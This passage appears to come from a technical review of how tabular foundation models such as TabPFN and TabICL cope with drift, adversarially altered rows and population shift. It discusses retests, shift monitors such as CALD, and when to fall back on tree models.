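If a transformer is weak on changes that its training tables lacked, the natural remedy is to add such changes to the tables. Drift-Resilient TabPFN (Helli et al., 2024) does this for gradual drift. A second random network takes the time as input and changes the strength of a few links in the causal model. In the example above, the link from blood pressure to heart strain might grow from 0.8 to 0.9 to 1.0 over three years. The transformer receives the time of each row and has to predict rows from the fourth year, so it predicts better if it extrapolates the trend.

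In a two-dimensional demonstration where clusters of points moved over time, the new model shifted its class boundary with them in future periods, while ordinary TabPFN largely kept the old boundary. On eight synthetic test datasets, the new model reached a ROC AUC of 0.844 in later periods, and no other method exceeded 0.749. On the ten real datasets, it scored 0.822 against 0.820 for the best alternative, a difference well within the margin of error, but its probabilities were more reliable, with an average calibration error of 0.062 instead of 0.083.

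The gain on synthetic data is good evidence that the training tables matter, because both TabPFN models trained on the same number of tables and could use the same context rows, but only one trained on tables with drift. The tiny gain on real data suggests that real shifts rarely resemble the generated ones, or that three years of drift rarely show how the data will change in the fourth. Helli and colleagues acknowledge that real shifts can be more complex than their generator allows.

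Nguyen and colleagues later retested the drift model on their own datasets, counting one hospital dataset twice because they had encoded its images in two ways. The model was on average 1.4 points less accurate on new rows than ordinary TabPFN, and they conclude that training for drift did not solve the problem. The entire loss came from images and texts. On the seven ordinary tables, the drift model was 0.3 points better on average, mostly because of a 3.8-point gain on the forest data.

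The retest also put the drift model at a disadvantage. Most of the datasets compare one population with another and contain no sequence of periods to extrapolate from. The drift model dates from 2024, whereas the study's ordinary TabPFN was the newer version 2.5, so some of the difference may reflect newer training. Even on forests like those in the context, the drift model scored 77.7 per cent and TabPFN 2.5 scored 90.4 per cent.

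### Small deliberate changes

The shifts described so far arose naturally, but people may also alter rows on purpose, for example to get a loan or hide a network intrusion. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, 2025) found that small, structured changes to query rows significantly lowered the accuracy of TabPFN and TabICL on finance, cybersecurity and healthcare data, even when the context stayed the same. Altered rows designed against these models also caused errors in two conventional methods, random forests and XGBoost.

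Djilani's defence gradually replaces context rows with altered ones, which improved robustness without changing the network's parameters. Whoever supplies the context can attempt this with far fewer resources than the adversarial training of Anwar and colleagues requires.

### Checks before and during deployment

The easiest safeguard is to fit a conventional model to the same rows and compare. The best reason to do this is that in-context models clearly lost on about 30 per cent of the datasets in *Beyond IID*, and it is hard to know in advance whether they will lose on a new table. A tuned tree model is a stronger test than one with default settings. If the tree model does much better than TabPFN on familiar rows, the table may be unlike the synthetic tables TabPFN was trained on, or it may be very large.

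Test rows should differ from context rows in the way that future rows will. A random split of the Cleveland patients would have given an estimated accuracy of 82 per cent, but accuracy in Hungary was 67 per cent. A bad split can also favour the wrong method. *Beyond IID* found that random splits considerably changed the ranking of methods in two datasets with natural groups. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes a similar effect over time. Methods that look up similar stored rows do very well on shuffled data but degrade markedly on later periods, while simpler neural networks degrade less.

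The evidence for rescaling is less direct, because none of these tests isolates its effect in TabPFN. Checking that new rows use the same units as the context is clearly worthwhile. Standardising each new batch by its own mean is riskier, because it would make a clinic full of very ill patients look average. Naim and Asher found that rescaling the answers as well as the inputs can reduce accuracy on ordinary prompts.

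During deployment, correct answers often arrive late, so some checks have to work without them. Nguyen and colleagues built one called CALD. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying right on a set of labelled rows. On a familiar batch these aims conflict, and the error on the labelled rows stays high. On an unfamiliar batch they conflict less, so an unusually low error sets off the alarm. A simpler monitor checks how confident the model is in its top answer. Averaging the published rates over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts gives:

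| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Confidence in the top answer | 95% | 55% |

Plain confidence performs nearly as well as the better version of CALD, even though CALD had the advantage of settings that the researchers chose using batches known to be shifted. Neither monitor can distinguish well between shifts that reduce accuracy and harmless ones, so an alarm is a reason to obtain some correct answers and measure accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the model has failed. The spectral warning sign of Hill and colleagues has a similar weakness. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that predictions are reliable either. When Cheng and colleagues tested whether the output of TabPFN v2 revealed rows from a class missing from its context, the ROC AUC was between 0.51 and 0.67, where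 0.5 is chance.

Updating an in-context model after its accuracy falls only requires new context rows, but dropping the old rows can help or hurt. When Helli and colleagues restricted the training rows to the latest period, CatBoost's ROC AUC in later periods rose from 0.613 to 0.684 on their synthetic data, which drifted strongly. On real data it fell from 0.794 to 0.752, presumably because having fewer rows hurt more than removing outdated ones helped. TabPFN showed the same pattern on another measure of accuracy.

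Falling back on a tree or linear model makes sense if that model does better on recent labelled rows. It helps when a table is unlike TabPFN's training data, but it helps little when the population has changed. A tree model fitted to the old rows also lacks information about the new population, and in the comparison over time CatBoost's performance fell exactly as much as TabPFN's. After such a change, the deployer needs labelled rows from the new site or period, whichever model they use.
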